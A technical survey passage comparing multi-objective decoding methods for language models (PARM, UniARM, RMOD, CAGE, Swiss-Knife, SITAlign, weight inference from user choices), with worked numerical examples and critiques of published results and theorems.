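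PARM won every comparison in Lin and colleagues' own tests. On the Alpaca models, it had the advantage of training for two passes through the data, while each of GenARM's ARMs trained for one. The extra pass can't explain all of the improvement, because both methods made one pass in the three-objective test, where PARM's lead in HV was largest, at 85%.

PARM's 224% lead over GenARM in MIP on Alpaca-7B looks inflated. When *UniARM* repeated the test with shorter answers, GenARM's MIP rose from 0.80 to 1.78, while no other method's MIP changed by more than 0.21. PARM's lead fell to 54%, which is still large.

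Chen and colleagues worked from the official code of both methods and got the opposite result. GenARM had the higher HV on both Alpaca models, and the MIPs were nearly equal on the smaller one. Training may again be part of the explanation. Each adapter trained for 1.6 hours, so GenARM's two ARMs together had twice as much training as PARM. Chen and colleagues also tested only helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.8, while about half of the random weights in PARM's training fell outside that range. Neither explanation has been tested, and the tables don't show how much results vary between training runs. PARM certainly saves computation, but its answers may not be better.

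An ablation, in which researchers change one part of a method at a time, suggests where the gains in Lin and colleagues' test came from. They compared three adapters of similar size on Alpaca-7B:

| Adapter | HV | MIP |
|---|---|---|
| SVD-LoRA, an earlier design with a diagonal middle matrix | 101.81 | 1.62 |
| PARM with only the varying part | 104.42 | 2.38 |
| PARM with shared and varying parts | 113.38 | 2.59 |

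All three were trained jointly on both objectives. Even the simplest had twice GenARM's MIP, but its HV was only 2.5 higher. The full middle matrix mostly raised MIP, and the shared part mostly raised HV. Joint training alone seems to have made the results follow the weights more closely, while most of the improvement in the Pareto front came from the adapter's design.

In one example from Lin and colleagues, changing the weights changed PARM's response to a prompt about committing insurance fraud without getting caught. With all the weight on helpfulness, PARM listed methods. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused and suggested looking for legal ways to save money. With equal weights, the answer was presented as a way to reduce the risk of getting caught, but the advice was to submit accurate claims with valid documents.

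### Adjusting shared features instead

According to *UniARM*, PARM's control is uneven because its two parts learn overlapping features, which the paper calls feature entanglement. Its example is a request for ways to vandalise a classroom. As the helpfulness weight fell from 0.6 to 0.5 and then 0.4, the helpfulness score of PARM's answer went from 3.75 to 11.13 to −3.64. UniARM's answers changed more smoothly, though their helpfulness score was higher at a weight of 0.2 (1.56) than at 0.4 (0.78). One prompt is weak evidence, because a small change in the weights can switch an answer between advice and refusal even when average scores change gradually.

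UniARM has no varying part that extracts features of its own. It trains one set of features for all objectives and uses the weights to adjust them. The input starts with a sentence describing each objective, such as "The response should be cheerful and amusing." The ARM's embedding layer turns each description into a vector $o_i$, and the program mixes the vectors in the user's proportions, $o' = \sum_i w_i o_i$. In each adapted layer, with input $h$, the calculation is then

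$$h' = (\theta_0 + B_1 W_1 A_1)\,h, \qquad \tilde h = (1 + \gamma) \odot h' + \eta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The lists $\gamma$ and $\eta$ have one number for each feature, and a small low-rank network computes them from $o'$. If a feature has the value 2, for example, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\eta = -1$ scale it to 3 and then shift it back to 2. The program can build the scaling and shifting into the layer before decoding, so they take no extra time per token. For the $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$ layer, the adapter has 16,048 parameters for any number of objectives.

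The second change is an extra loss. For each random setting of the weights, reward models score both responses in a pair, and the response with the higher weighted sum is labelled as better overall. Training adds the ARM loss on these labels, multiplied by a constant (0.5 on the Alpaca task), to PARM's loss. *UniARM* presents the extra loss as a way to prevent overfitting to single objectives, but it also counteracts the voting effect. In the tweets example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the overall label favours the parody. The extra loss would change the parody's lead from −0.35 to 0.44, which restores the right ranking.

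The overall label shows which response wins but not by how much. It also requires a reward model for every objective, which ordinary ARM training does not.

On Alpaca-7B, UniARM raised HV over PARM by 18.5% and MIP by 30.2%. The ablation separates the two changes:

| | HV | MIP |
|---|---|---|
| PARM | 108.95 | 2.75 |
| UniARM with scaling and shifting only | 99.52 | 2.20 |
| UniARM with shared features, no extra loss | 123.53 | 3.23 |
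| Full UniARM | 129.16 | 3.58 |

Scaling and shifting alone did worse than PARM, probably because it could only adjust features that the frozen layers already produced. Adding trained shared features for it to adjust let it outperform PARM without the extra loss. The new architecture therefore accounts for over two-thirds of the gain in HV and more than half of the gain in MIP. The ablation measures only the results, so it is unclear whether the architecture works by reducing entanglement. The rest of the gain deserves some caution because the reward models that supply the overall labels also grade the answers.

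The gains over PARM were smaller in the other tests, at 9.1% in HV and 6.8% in MIP on Alpaca-65B, and 5.4% in HV and 10.7% in MIP with three objectives on Tulu-2-13B.

### Which errors joint training removes

In the conflict example, an answer earns (4, 0) or (0, 4) if it starts with A and (3, 3) if it starts with B. A language model guided by perfect separate ARMs starts with A 58% of the time instead of the optimal 27%.

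A joint ARM scores each ending on both objectives together, before the endings are added up. If it learned the weighted sums of rewards exactly, both endings after A would score 2, both endings after B would score 3, and the decoder would open with A as often as it should. PARM's voting shrinks the lead of B's endings from 1 to 0.45, so even with perfect training the decoder would open with A 39% of the time. With UniARM's extra loss it would do so 26% of the time, though this is so close to the optimum only by coincidence, because of the numbers in this example. Joint training therefore repairs the conflict error fully in principle, but only partly with PARM's loss.

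Joint training does not correct the other error, which is that ARMs count every ending equally, however unlikely the base policy is to write it. In the long-shot example, both objectives give every response the same reward, so a joint ARM learns the same scores as separate ones. The decoder still opens with A 59% of the time instead of 28%.

Xu and colleagues state that an ARM can guide a frozen model to any distribution that ordinary reward models can reach. Token scores exist that would steer the long shot correctly, giving A a probability of 28% and B 72%, then strongly favouring the good ending after A. But if the program adds up these scores over finished responses, responses beginning with B score about 0.3 higher than A's good ending, even though they should get a reward of 2 and A's good ending should get 3. Training on comparisons of finished responses would correct that ranking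 and so spoil the steering. A larger model or more comparisons would not help, because the loss does not account for the base policy. Choosing among several complete responses corrects this error for a joint ARM, as it does for separate ARMs.

Lin and colleagues added GenARM's scores without first equalising their spreads, so the published results do not show how much of the gain comes from resolving conflicts between objectives. A fairer test would calibrate the separate ARMs, give both methods the same total training, and compare the methods on prompts where the objectives conflict and on prompts where they agree.

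### The price of training jointly

With separate ARMs, a builder who wants to add humour trains only one more ARM. PARM has to be retrained on all the objectives. A builder could try adding a new matrix $M_i$ and training only that, but the shared matrices would have been trained only on the old objectives, and the old objectives' matrices would not have been trained on mixtures that include the new one. UniARM takes text descriptions of objectives, but a model trained on only two or three descriptions has little basis for interpreting a new one without further training.

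A joint model also takes more work to correct. If the harmlessness labels turn out to be faulty, the builder has to retrain the model and retest every objective, because all the objectives share its parameters.

Joint training needs the labels for all objectives at the same time. PARM draws a separate batch for each objective, so different objectives can use different prompts and responses. UniARM's overall label, however, needs a score for every objective on the same pair.

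A joint model must also generalise to weights it has not trained on. If each of PARM's updates on the Alpaca task used 32 comparisons per objective, two passes through 8,000 comparisons made 500 updates, each with a random setting of the weights. Five hundred settings are plenty for two objectives, but with five objectives and uniformly random weights, the chance that one of the weights exceeds 0.9 is 1 in 2,000. In that case, 500 updates would probably include no setting for a user who cares almost entirely about one objective.

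How the random weights are drawn can decide whether training works. *Which Preferences to Train On?* tested this on language models that take the weights in the prompt. Drawing mostly near-equal weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it collapsed the Pareto front for humour and helpfulness. Drawing mostly extreme weights restored it. The paper's method, MAESTRO, starts with uniform draws and keeps shifting them towards the weights at which the model currently gets the least reward.

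For an ARM, the training loss would be a poor guide to which weights need more training. On pairs where two objectives' labels always disagree, the lowest possible loss is 0.69 at equal weights and 0.33 at weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A program that chose the weights with the highest losses would therefore drift towards equal weights, even if the ARM had already learned them perfectly. Scoring steered answers at several weight settings is slower, but it measures how well the ARM steers at each one.

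Separate ARMs suit a project whose objectives are still changing, or whose labels come from different teams at different times. Carleton and colleagues' tests, in which separate value models beat a joint one, are another reason to consider separate training. A joint ARM makes the most sense when the list of objectives is settled, there are enough of them for repeated forward passes to matter, and results at mixed weights still cluster after calibration. Running a joint ARM with all the weight on each objective in turn still gives single-objective scores, as in CAGE+, a variant of Chen and colleagues' method, but this again requires one forward pass per objective.

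## Replacing the fixed weighted sum with another rule

Separate and joint scorers both apply user-supplied weights at every token. A builder may want a different rule if users haven't given any weights, or if one objective, usually harmlessness, must stay above a minimum however helpful the response is. Another rule may also be needed if one scorer is faulty, because a fixed weight lets its errors affect the combined score every time.

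To compare the alternatives, suppose the decoder is choosing the next block of its answer about the president's tweets. The base policy writes four candidates with equal probability, and the scorers rate them as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Forgery | Labelled mock-up | Parody account | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 9 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Harmlessness | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With $\beta = 1$, and equal weights wherever a rule needs weights, the rules give these probabilities:

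| Rule | Forgery | Mock-up | Parody | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 49% | 29% | 18% | 4% |
| Worst-case weights | 10% | 25% | 34% | 31% |
| Bargaining | 47% | 16% | 16% | 20% |
| Normalised pairwise comparison | 17% | 32% | 35% | 16% |
| Helpfulness, with average harmlessness at least 3 | 21% | 41% | 34% | 4% |
| Helpfulness, after removing candidates below 3 | 0% | 88% | 12% | 0% |

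### Giving the weight to the worst-served objective

If nobody has supplied weights, the program can choose them to protect whichever objective is doing worst. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, set this up as a game at each block $z$:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{w}\;\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[V_i(sz)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

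For any policy $\pi$, taking the minimum puts all the weight on the objective with the lowest average value. The policy therefore has to raise that lowest average without moving too far from the base policy.

The expression is linear in $w$ and concave in $\pi$, so the minimax theorem allows the maximum and minimum to change places. For fixed weights, the best policy is the usual exponential one. Substituting it leaves a function of the weights alone, which the program minimises:

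$$F(w)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\Big[\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i V_i(sz)\Big)\Big].$$

The derivative of $F$ with respect to $w_i$ is the average of $V_i$ under the steered policy. Moving a little weight from an objective with a higher average to one with a lower average therefore lowers $F$. Such moves can keep lowering $F$ until all objectives with positive weight have the same average and any objective with zero weight has an average at least as high.

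In the example, equal weights give an average helpfulness of 6.86 and an average harmlessness of 2.29. As weight moves to harmlessness, the two averages converge, and they meet at 3.76 when helpfulness has a weight of 0.22 and harmlessness 0.78.

The guarantee covers averages, not individual answers. The policy still writes the forgery 10% of the time, and its refusals offset this in the average. The guarantee also assumes that the value functions are accurate and that the base policy writes everything after the current block.

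A more serious assumption is that the scores of different objectives are directly comparable. Bradley–Terry training leaves their zero points arbitrary, which doesn't matter under a weighted sum but does here. In the example, adding 5 to every harmlessness score would cut the weight on harmlessness to 0.47, and the forgery would replace the parody as the candidate with the highest weighted score. Similarly, a faulty scorer that gives every candidate a low score receives most of the weight.

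The practical algorithm, RMOD, samples $K$ blocks from the base policy, starts from equal weights, adjusts them a set number of times, and keeps the block with the highest weighted score, which in the example is the parody. But the highest-scoring block can be lopsided. If the candidates scored (9, 1), (1, 9) and (4, 4), the optimal weights would be equal and RMOD would pick one of the first two.

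The published weight update also departs from the derivation by multiplying each objective's average by that objective's current weight. If the program rescales the weights after each step, they settle at 0.36 and 0.64 in the example, and the mock-up wins. The update also weights each sampled block by its base probability, which the sampling already accounts for. A builder can avoid both problems by counting the samples equally, multiplying each weight by $\exp(-\eta\,\bar V_i)$, and then rescaling the weights. Here $\bar V_i$ is the objective's current average and $\eta$ is a small step size.

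Son and colleagues report that weak guidance keeps the weights nearly equal and strong guidance concentrates them on the worst objective, but the exact solution can do the reverse. At $\beta = 5$ in the example, steering is too weak to close the gap between the averages, so all the weight goes to harmlessness. Son and colleagues probably see nearly equal weights under weak guidance because their update steps shrink as guidance weakens, so the program stops before the weights have moved far.

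RMOD was tested on HH dialogues with Gemma-2-2b-it, a 2024 model, and chose among 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens each. GPT-4o scored each answer for helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer won if the lower of its two scores was higher than the lower of the unsteered answer's two scores.

| | Reward on the worst-served objective | Worst-case win rate | Seconds per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 1.27 | 59.1% | 3.28 |
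| Equal weights, same blocks | 1.12 | 57.6% | 3.14 |
| Model fine-tuned on RMOD's answers | 1.00 | 57.9% | 0.32 |
| Reinforcement learning, equal weights | 0.78 | 54.6% | 0.32 |

The rewards come from the same models that labelled the value functions' training data, so the win rates are a more independent measure. But with 1,024 prompts, the 1.5-point lead over equal weights could be chance. Generating 16 full answers and keeping the most helpful one, without considering harmlessness, reached 58.5%. Selecting only for harmlessness did worse with 16 answers (51.1%) than with four (52.7%), which Son and colleagues attribute to over-optimisation of the harmlessness scorer.

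RMOD also outperformed equal weights with up to ten objectives on ValuePrism, a dataset about human values, rights and duties, although both methods got worse as objectives were added. Searching for the weights added less than 4.5% to the generation time. The fine-tuned model may suit a builder who never wants to change the rule better, since it kept much of the improvement in a tenth of the time.

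### Letting the objectives bargain

CAGE, the method in Chen and colleagues' work on common-agency games, does use the user's weights, but only as upper limits. In economics, a common-agency game has several principals who each offer payments to influence one shared agent. Here the principals are the objectives and the agent is the language model. Objective $i$ gives token $a$ a score $q_i(a)$ and offers an incentive $y_i(a)$ between 0 and $w_i q_i(a)$. The decoder adds the total incentive, divided by $\beta$, to each token's logit, which gives the steered policy $\pi$. Each objective's utility is the weighted score it gets, minus what it pays:

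$$u_i=\sum_a\pi(a)\big(w_i q_i(a)-y_i(a)\big).$$

At an equilibrium, changing one objective's incentives alone cannot raise that objective's utility. At every token, the algorithm looks for an equilibrium over the base policy's 50 most likely candidates. It repeatedly solves each objective's problem while holding the others' incentives fixed, until the incentives stop changing.

Calculus gives a simpler description of the result. The derivative of $u_i$ with respect to $y_i(a)$ is

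$$\pi(a)\Big(\frac{w_i q_i(a)-y_i(a)-u_i}{\beta}-1\Big),$$

and setting it to zero, with incentives not allowed below zero, gives

$$y_i(a)=\max\big(0,\;w_i q_i(a)-c_i\big),\qquad c_i=u_i+\beta.$$

CAGE is a weighted sum that counts each objective's scores only above a threshold, and the game sets the thresholds. A program could search for one threshold per objective instead of 50 separate incentives.

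In the example, the thresholds are 3.43 for helpfulness and 2.26 for harmlessness. The weighted helpfulness scores are 4.5, 3, 2 and 0, so only the forgery passes the helpfulness threshold. Only the refusal passes the harmlessness threshold. The two compromises pass neither, and their probabilities fall below the base policy's 25%. An objective also can't penalize a token, because incentives can't be negative. This makes bargaining a poor choice for a builder who wants harmlessness to act as a veto.

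When $\beta$ is small compared with the scores, the thresholds fall and the token with the highest weighted sum is again the most likely choice. At $\beta = 0.1$ in the example, the forgery has a 95% probability.

Chen and colleagues state five theorems about the game, but a small example contradicts the third and a formula used to prove the first. The first theorem states that the equilibrium policy is unique. The third states that, with $J$ objectives, this policy maximises the user's weighted score minus $J$ times the KL penalty and $J$ times another penalty for making any token much rarer. The example has $\beta = 1$, two equally likely tokens and two identical objectives, each of which gives the tokens weighted scores of 3 and 0. Each objective's best response is to pay 0.27 for the first token, which gives that token a probability of 63%. The third theorem's formula gives 61%, and the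 formula in the uniqueness proof gives 79%. Uniqueness may still hold, but it needs another proof.

The second theorem shows that if the algorithm converges, no objective can improve its utility by a small change, but it doesn't prove convergence. The fifth bounds how much each objective loses along the way, and is also useful only if the algorithm converges. The fourth shows that small errors in the scores cause only small changes in the policy, provided $\beta$ is large enough. But the required $\beta$ is so large that no objective would offer any incentive, so the theorem doesn't cover a decoder that is actually steering.

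The experiments used GenARM's trained ARMs. The score for each token was the log-probability from the ARM minus that from the base policy.

| Test | Compared with | HV: older method | HV: game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, Alpaca-7B | GenARM | 110.66 | 261.26 |
| Safety, Alpaca-65B | GenARM | 262.23 | 356.32 |
| Safety, Alpaca-7B, one joint ARM (CAGE+) | PARM | 102.64 | 176.60 |
| Assistant, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | GenARM | 7.17 | 7.26 |

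CAGE+, which takes its scores from a single PARM model, also had a higher MIP than PARM (0.667 against 0.502).

The comparison behind the impressive safety results changes more than the rule. GenARM added its weighted scores at a guidance strength of 1, while CAGE used $\beta = 0.1$, a strength of 10. Strength matters, because CAGE's HV fell from 271 to 219 when Chen and colleagues weakened the guidance by raising $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.4. Testing a weighted sum of the same scores, at the same strength and over the same 50 tokens, would show what the game itself adds.

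The grading may also favour CAGE. Chen and colleagues state that they used the same two oracle reward models for the initial reward assignment and the final evaluation on the safety task.

On the assistant task, CAGE's advantage nearly disappeared. HV rose from 1.60 to 2.26 on mixtures of helpfulness and humour, but fell by 0.28 on mixtures of harmlessness and humour. Solving the game also tripled the time per prompt, from 22.3 to 67.0 seconds.

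### Comparing candidates in pairs

Swiss-Knife, from Karmakar and colleagues, is meant for the case of an unreliable scorer. A 3-billion-parameter model drafts seven versions of the next step. Three scorers, each a small adapter on a shared 7-billion-parameter model, rate every version for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The program subtracts each scorer's average over the seven versions and divides by its standard deviation. It then combines the results with the user's weights into one score $\mu_i$ per candidate, and estimates the uncertainty $\sigma_i$ of that score. The candidates meet in pairs, and each one's rating follows the form

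$$R_i=\sum_{j\ne i} g\Big(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{s(\sigma_i,\sigma_j)}\Big),$$

where $g$ is an increasing function, such as one that turns a difference into a probability of winning, and $s$ grows with the uncertainty of the two scores. The program finally draws a candidate at random, favouring those with high ratings.

If all the scores are equally uncertain, the ratings put the candidates in the same order as $\mu_i$ does. In the example, the parody moves into first place because of the normalisation. Harmlessness scores vary less than helpfulness scores, so dividing by the standard deviation gives harmlessness more influence.

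Unlike worst-case weighting, normalising within each batch prevents a scorer's scale and zero point from affecting the weights. But it also lets candidates that cannot win affect which candidate does. For example, removing the last-placed refusal from the batch would put the mock-up ahead of the parody. Dividing by a fixed constant instead, as in the earlier calibration procedure, avoids this.

The stability theorem applies to a scorer whose errors are at most $\varepsilon$. A program that always picks the highest-scoring candidate can switch completely to another one once $\varepsilon$ exceeds half the gap between the top two scores. If the program instead uses pairwise ratings and selects randomly at temperature $T$, its selection probabilities change by at most an amount proportional to $\varepsilon/T$.

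The random selection provides this protection, not the pairwise comparison. Sampling from a weighted sum has the same kind of bound, with $\beta$ in place of $T$, and always picking the highest pairwise rating would be as fragile as always picking the highest score. The theorem doesn't cover the system Karmakar and colleagues ran, because they standardise the ratings again before sampling, which magnifies tiny differences when the candidates are nearly tied.

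Their test of the uncertainty estimates supports the same conclusion. Randomly shuffling the estimates among the candidates made no significant difference, so the estimates did not identify which scores were unreliable. Karmakar and colleagues predicted this because the estimates measure how sharply a scorer concentrates its token probabilities rather than how wrong its reward is.

Swiss-Knife had the best balance of quality, safety and honesty among the six methods tested, with a harmonic mean of 0.797, compared with 0.750 for the unsteered 7-billion-parameter model. Turning off normalisation lowered the mean by 0.217 on half of the prompts. In a separate test on 125 prompts, Swiss-Knife's average toxicity score was 47% lower than that of a version that decided each match by scores alone, ignoring uncertainty. The number of highly toxic answers fell from nine (7.2%) to four (3.2%).

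It is unclear how much of this comes from the scorers. At the settings used, a candidate one standard deviation above average is only 1.4 times as likely to be picked as an average one. Selection is therefore close to random, which may explain why the weights had so little effect. Also, an instruction-tuned drafting model writes all the text, but the results are compared with those of a different, unsteered model. A better baseline would pick at random among the drafting model's drafts.

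The ablation is inconclusive on this point because it removed normalisation everywhere at once. Without normalisation, the tournament ratings were hundreds of times larger than the scorers' own term, so the choice also became much less random. Changing the objectives takes 0.05 milliseconds, but generation slows from 24.5 to 2.13 tokens per second.

### Setting a floor under an average

People often want one quality to be as good as possible and the others merely good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*, and *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* applies it to decoding with a method called SITAlign. At each token it maximises the expected reward for one objective, minus the KL penalty, on condition that the expected reward for every other objective stays above a floor. With one floor $b$ under objective 2, the solution is

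$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\Big(\frac{Q_1(sa)+\lambda\,Q_2(sa)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Q_i$ is the expected final reward for objective $i$. The multiplier $\lambda$ is zero if the condition holds without help, and otherwise just large enough to satisfy it. The builder sets a floor in place of a weight, and the program works out the weight afresh at each token.

In the example, a harmlessness floor of 3 requires $\lambda = 1.83$, which makes the mock-up the most likely choice. The forgery still has a 21% chance of being chosen because the floor applies to average harmlessness, as in the method of Chittepu and colleagues. If no candidate reaches the floor, the problem has no solution.

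SITAlign estimates $\lambda$ using a quadratic approximation around $\lambda = 0$, where no steering has taken place. This estimate can be badly wrong. In the example, the base policy's average harmlessness is 3.25, already above the floor, so the formula for this single floor sets $\lambda$ to zero. Guidance for helpfulness then raises the forgery's probability to 95%, which lowers average harmlessness to 1.1.

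The stated reason for the approximation is that an iterative search would take too long during decoding. But SITAlign, like Transfer-Q, estimates $Q_i$ by generating trial completions for ten candidate tokens, and searching for a few multipliers would take almost no time by comparison.

Its two main theorems assume that some policy exceeds every floor by a margin. They bound the error in a quantity that combines the main reward, the KL penalty and the floors. This bound doesn't limit how far any one answer, or even the average over answers, can fall below a floor.

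The paper's procedure for choosing the floor is useful with any decoder. It groups responses by their harmlessness reward, which ranged from −36 to 0, and uses GPT-4 to estimate what share of each group is harmless. Above −12, the share was over 90%. A developer can set the floor at the reward that matches an acceptable failure rate, though with a floor of −12, up to one in ten answers above it was still harmful.

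On PKU-SafeRLHF, with Zephyr-7B-β from 2023, the floor corresponded to winning or tying half of the harmlessness comparisons with the baseline. SITAlign beat policy mixing on helpfulness by 22.3%, but policy mixing gave more harmless answers. Part of SITAlign's lead may therefore come from a different trade-off between the two, which policy mixing might have matched if it had put less weight on harmlessness.

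### Treating some objectives as vetoes

Requiring a minimum average score still lets good answers offset bad ones. *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, an ICML 2026 position paper, argues that systems serving people with different values must separate objectives that may be traded off from non-negotiable constraints. It draws on two branches of reinforcement learning, one for trade-offs between objectives and one for safety constraints, and proposes learning representations of both during training so that users can adjust the trade-offs later without retraining.

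*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) makes a similar distinction between horizontal trade-offs and vertical vetoes, such as safety or legal requirements that override helpfulness rather than being traded off against it. A fixed weighted sum cannot express a veto, because a large enough helpfulness score can outweigh harmlessness, whatever finite weight it has.

A decoder can apply a veto by first discarding every candidate below the floor. In the example, this removes the forgery, and the decoder then picks the mock-up as the most helpful remaining candidate. Karmakar and colleagues suggest the same step for Swiss-Knife, whose random selection sometimes picks a mildly harmful continuation when the model should have declined.

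The floor guarantees only that no chosen block had a *predicted* score below it. A prefix value function predicts an average over possible endings, so an opening can pass even if a few of its likely endings are dangerous. The builder should therefore check the finished response with a full reward model, and prepare a fixed reply for cases where every candidate fails. If the floor is too high, ordinary requests will get that reply. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* recommends testing the veto by measuring whether the constraint holds under pressure, rather than by measuring average helpfulness.

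## Inferring a user's weights from choices and examples

Few people know whether to give harmlessness a weight of 0.6 or 0.7, but most can say which of two answers they prefer. A program can estimate the weights from these choices.

### From one choice to an estimate

The standard model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to a weighted sum of rewards. A user with weights $w$ prefers response $a$ to response $b$ with probability

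$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(w\cdot(r(a)-r(b))\big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\big(r_i(a)-r_i(b)\big)\Big).$$

Unlike reward-model training, this takes the rewards as known. The program only has to find a few weights, so it needs far fewer choices.

Suppose the objectives are helpfulness and harmlessness, and the program starts with three equally likely candidates for the user's weights. The user then picks a response that scores 1 point lower on helpfulness and 2 points higher on harmlessness than the alternative. Using Bayes' rule, the program multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability that a user with those weights would make this choice, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

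| Weights (helpful, harmless) | Prior | Weighted difference | Probability of this choice | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.33 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| 0, 1 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The posterior becomes the prior for the next choice. A real program would use a finer grid of weights, but the calculation is the same.

The decoder can steer with the average weights, now 0.33 for helpfulness and 0.67 for harmlessness. The combined score is linear in the weights, so averaging the weights gives the same score as averaging the three candidates' scores. In the earlier example where the next word was "can", "might" or "cannot", the user's choice lowers the probability of "can" from 62% to 50%. Using only the most likely candidate would lower it to 29%, because the decoder would ignore helpfulness after a single answer. The steering scores must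 be on the same scale as the rewards used to explain the choice, or a weight of 0.67 will have a different effect in the decoder.

### Choosing the next question

A question is useless if every candidate user would answer it the same way. If one response is better by 1 on both objectives, all three candidates prefer it 73% of the time, so the answer doesn't help distinguish between them. If it is better by 2 on helpfulness and worse by 2 on harmlessness, they prefer it 88%, 50% and 12% of the time. On average, the answer then removes 0.26 of the remaining 1.44 bits of uncertainty (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). With differences of 1 instead of 2, it would remove only 0.09 bits. Good questions therefore make the user trade one objective against the other, with differences large enough to notice.

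A program that only needs to find the best answer to the current prompt doesn't have to learn the user's weights precisely. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, which generates a pool of responses and picks the one that looks best so far. It compares this response with the alternative that could be better by the largest margin under any weights that are still plausible, and stops when no alternative could be better by more than a small margin.

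UserAlign also assumes that the user makes no errors when choosing, so each choice rules out all the weights that disagree with it. The user's choice in the example rules out every helpfulness weight above 2/3. Suppose the pool now contains the four candidates from the previous section, with the same (helpfulness, harmlessness) scores: forgery (9, 1), labelled mock-up (6, 3), parody account (4, 4) and refusal (0, 5). At the average weights, the parody is narrowly ahead. Its strongest rival is the forgery, which would beat it by 2.3 if the helpfulness weight were 2/3. The program therefore asks the user to choose between these two. Choosing the parody rules out every helpfulness weight above 3/8, and choosing the forgery rules out every weight below that.

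Pădurean and colleagues tested the method on 960 paid participants, who either played a described persona or followed their own tastes. The pools contained 20 food suggestions or 40 images. Instead of named objectives, the method used general-purpose embeddings, which are lists of 64 or 512 numbers that summarise a text or an image. The table shows how often participants preferred the selected response to the generating model's default.

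| | Food, 10 questions | Images, 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| UserAlign, playing a persona | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| UserAlign, own tastes | 85.8% | 82.4% |
| Random questions, playing a persona | 78.3% | 81.5% |
| Random questions, own tastes | 76.7% | 79.2% |

Finding a favourite among 20 suggestions by direct comparison would take 19 questions, so reaching 85.8% with ten is a good result. The standard errors are three to four points, so the advantage over random questions could be due to chance for people choosing images by their own tastes.

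UserAlign only ranks finished responses and starts afresh with every prompt, whereas *T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) steers generation token by token and keeps what it has learned from earlier prompts. It trains a small reward network on the user's choices and adds the network's score to the base policy's probability for each candidate token. For every prompt, it generates two responses at once. One takes the token with the highest combined score at each step. The other adds a bonus for tokens whose predicted reward is uncertain, so that the user's choice between the two responses provides more information for training the network.

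GPT-4o simulated the user in these experiments, with instructions to prefer creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers. Most of the improvement came within 20 choices, and scores peaked after 40 to 60. On three models from 2023 and 2024, T-POP's average score from a separate reward model was 14.7% higher than that of Amulet, which steers with a written description of the preference. On Llama-3.1-8B the two methods' scores were nearly equal (0.535 and 0.5325). As in other tests of guidance strength, the score fell when the learned reward had too much weight.

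Qu and colleagues also reversed some of the choices to see how much noise the method could tolerate:

| Choices reversed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.656 |
| 30% | 0.649 |
| 50% | 0.610 |
| 90% | 0.493 |
| Untrained reward network | 0.451 |

The T-POP paper presents the small drop in score with 30% of choices reversed as evidence of robustness. But reversing half of the choices at random removes all information about the user, so the score should fall to about the level of the untrained network. Instead, over three-quarters of the improvement remained. Either the score rewards something that T-POP does regardless of the user's choices, or steering with an untrained network damages the text and makes the baseline too low. A builder who repeats this test should include the unsteered model and a network trained entirely on random choices.

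### Scores from prompts when there are no preference data

So far, each objective has had a trained scorer or one that the program learned from the user. If nobody has collected comparisons for an objective such as "old-fashioned", a builder can run the same language model with two prompts and use the difference between its predictions as a score.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, compare a plain prompt, "You are an AI assistant", with one that adds an attribute, such as "You are an emotional AI assistant". If $c_0$ is the plain prompt and $c_i$ the one with attribute $i$, the score for token $a$ is

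$$\log \pi(a \mid s, c_i) - \log \pi(a \mid s, c_0).$$

If "thrilled" has a probability of 0.04 with the emotional prompt and 0.01 with the plain one, its score is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. The sum of the token scores in a finished response is the reward for the whole response. The same scores can therefore explain a user's past choices and steer new text, which keeps both on the same scale. Scoring each token requires one forward pass per attribute and one for the plain prompt, but a small model can compute the scores while a larger one generates the text.

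The contrast is stronger if the second prompt asks for the opposite quality. In *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025) build an expert prompt and an adversarial prompt for each objective. They score sampled responses with a reward model, then use the best and worst as examples to generate even better and worse ones. A stronger language model takes the most extreme responses and writes an instruction for producing each kind. The method needs no training, but it needs a reward model for every objective, so a builder who has no way to score responses can't use it.

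On Phi-2, a small model from 2023, the prompts for helpfulness raised the helpfulness reward on HH-RLHF from 1.43 to 1.76, and the prompts for harmlessness raised the harmlessness reward from −0.53 to −0.20. On Llama-2-7B and another dataset, the harmlessness prompts made almost no difference (−0.55 before and −0.56 after). The decoding formula of Fu and colleagues also uses the base policy's probabilities only to exclude unlikely tokens. If the two prompts give the same predictions, the formula picks at random among the remaining tokens. Drift avoids this by adding the contrast to the base policy's logits.

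A prompted score measures what the model associates with a word, which may differ from what the user means by it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that prompting may fail to capture some attributes. Before using a prompted score, a builder can check whether it ranks a few dozen hand-labelled responses correctly.

### Fitting weights to a few dozen examples

Drift scores a user's past choices on about 40 attributes, fits a weight to each, and steers with the seven that have the largest weights. Let $\bar d$ be the list of average score differences between the responses the user chose and the ones they rejected. The weights are

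$$w = \frac{\bar d}{\lVert \bar d \rVert},$$

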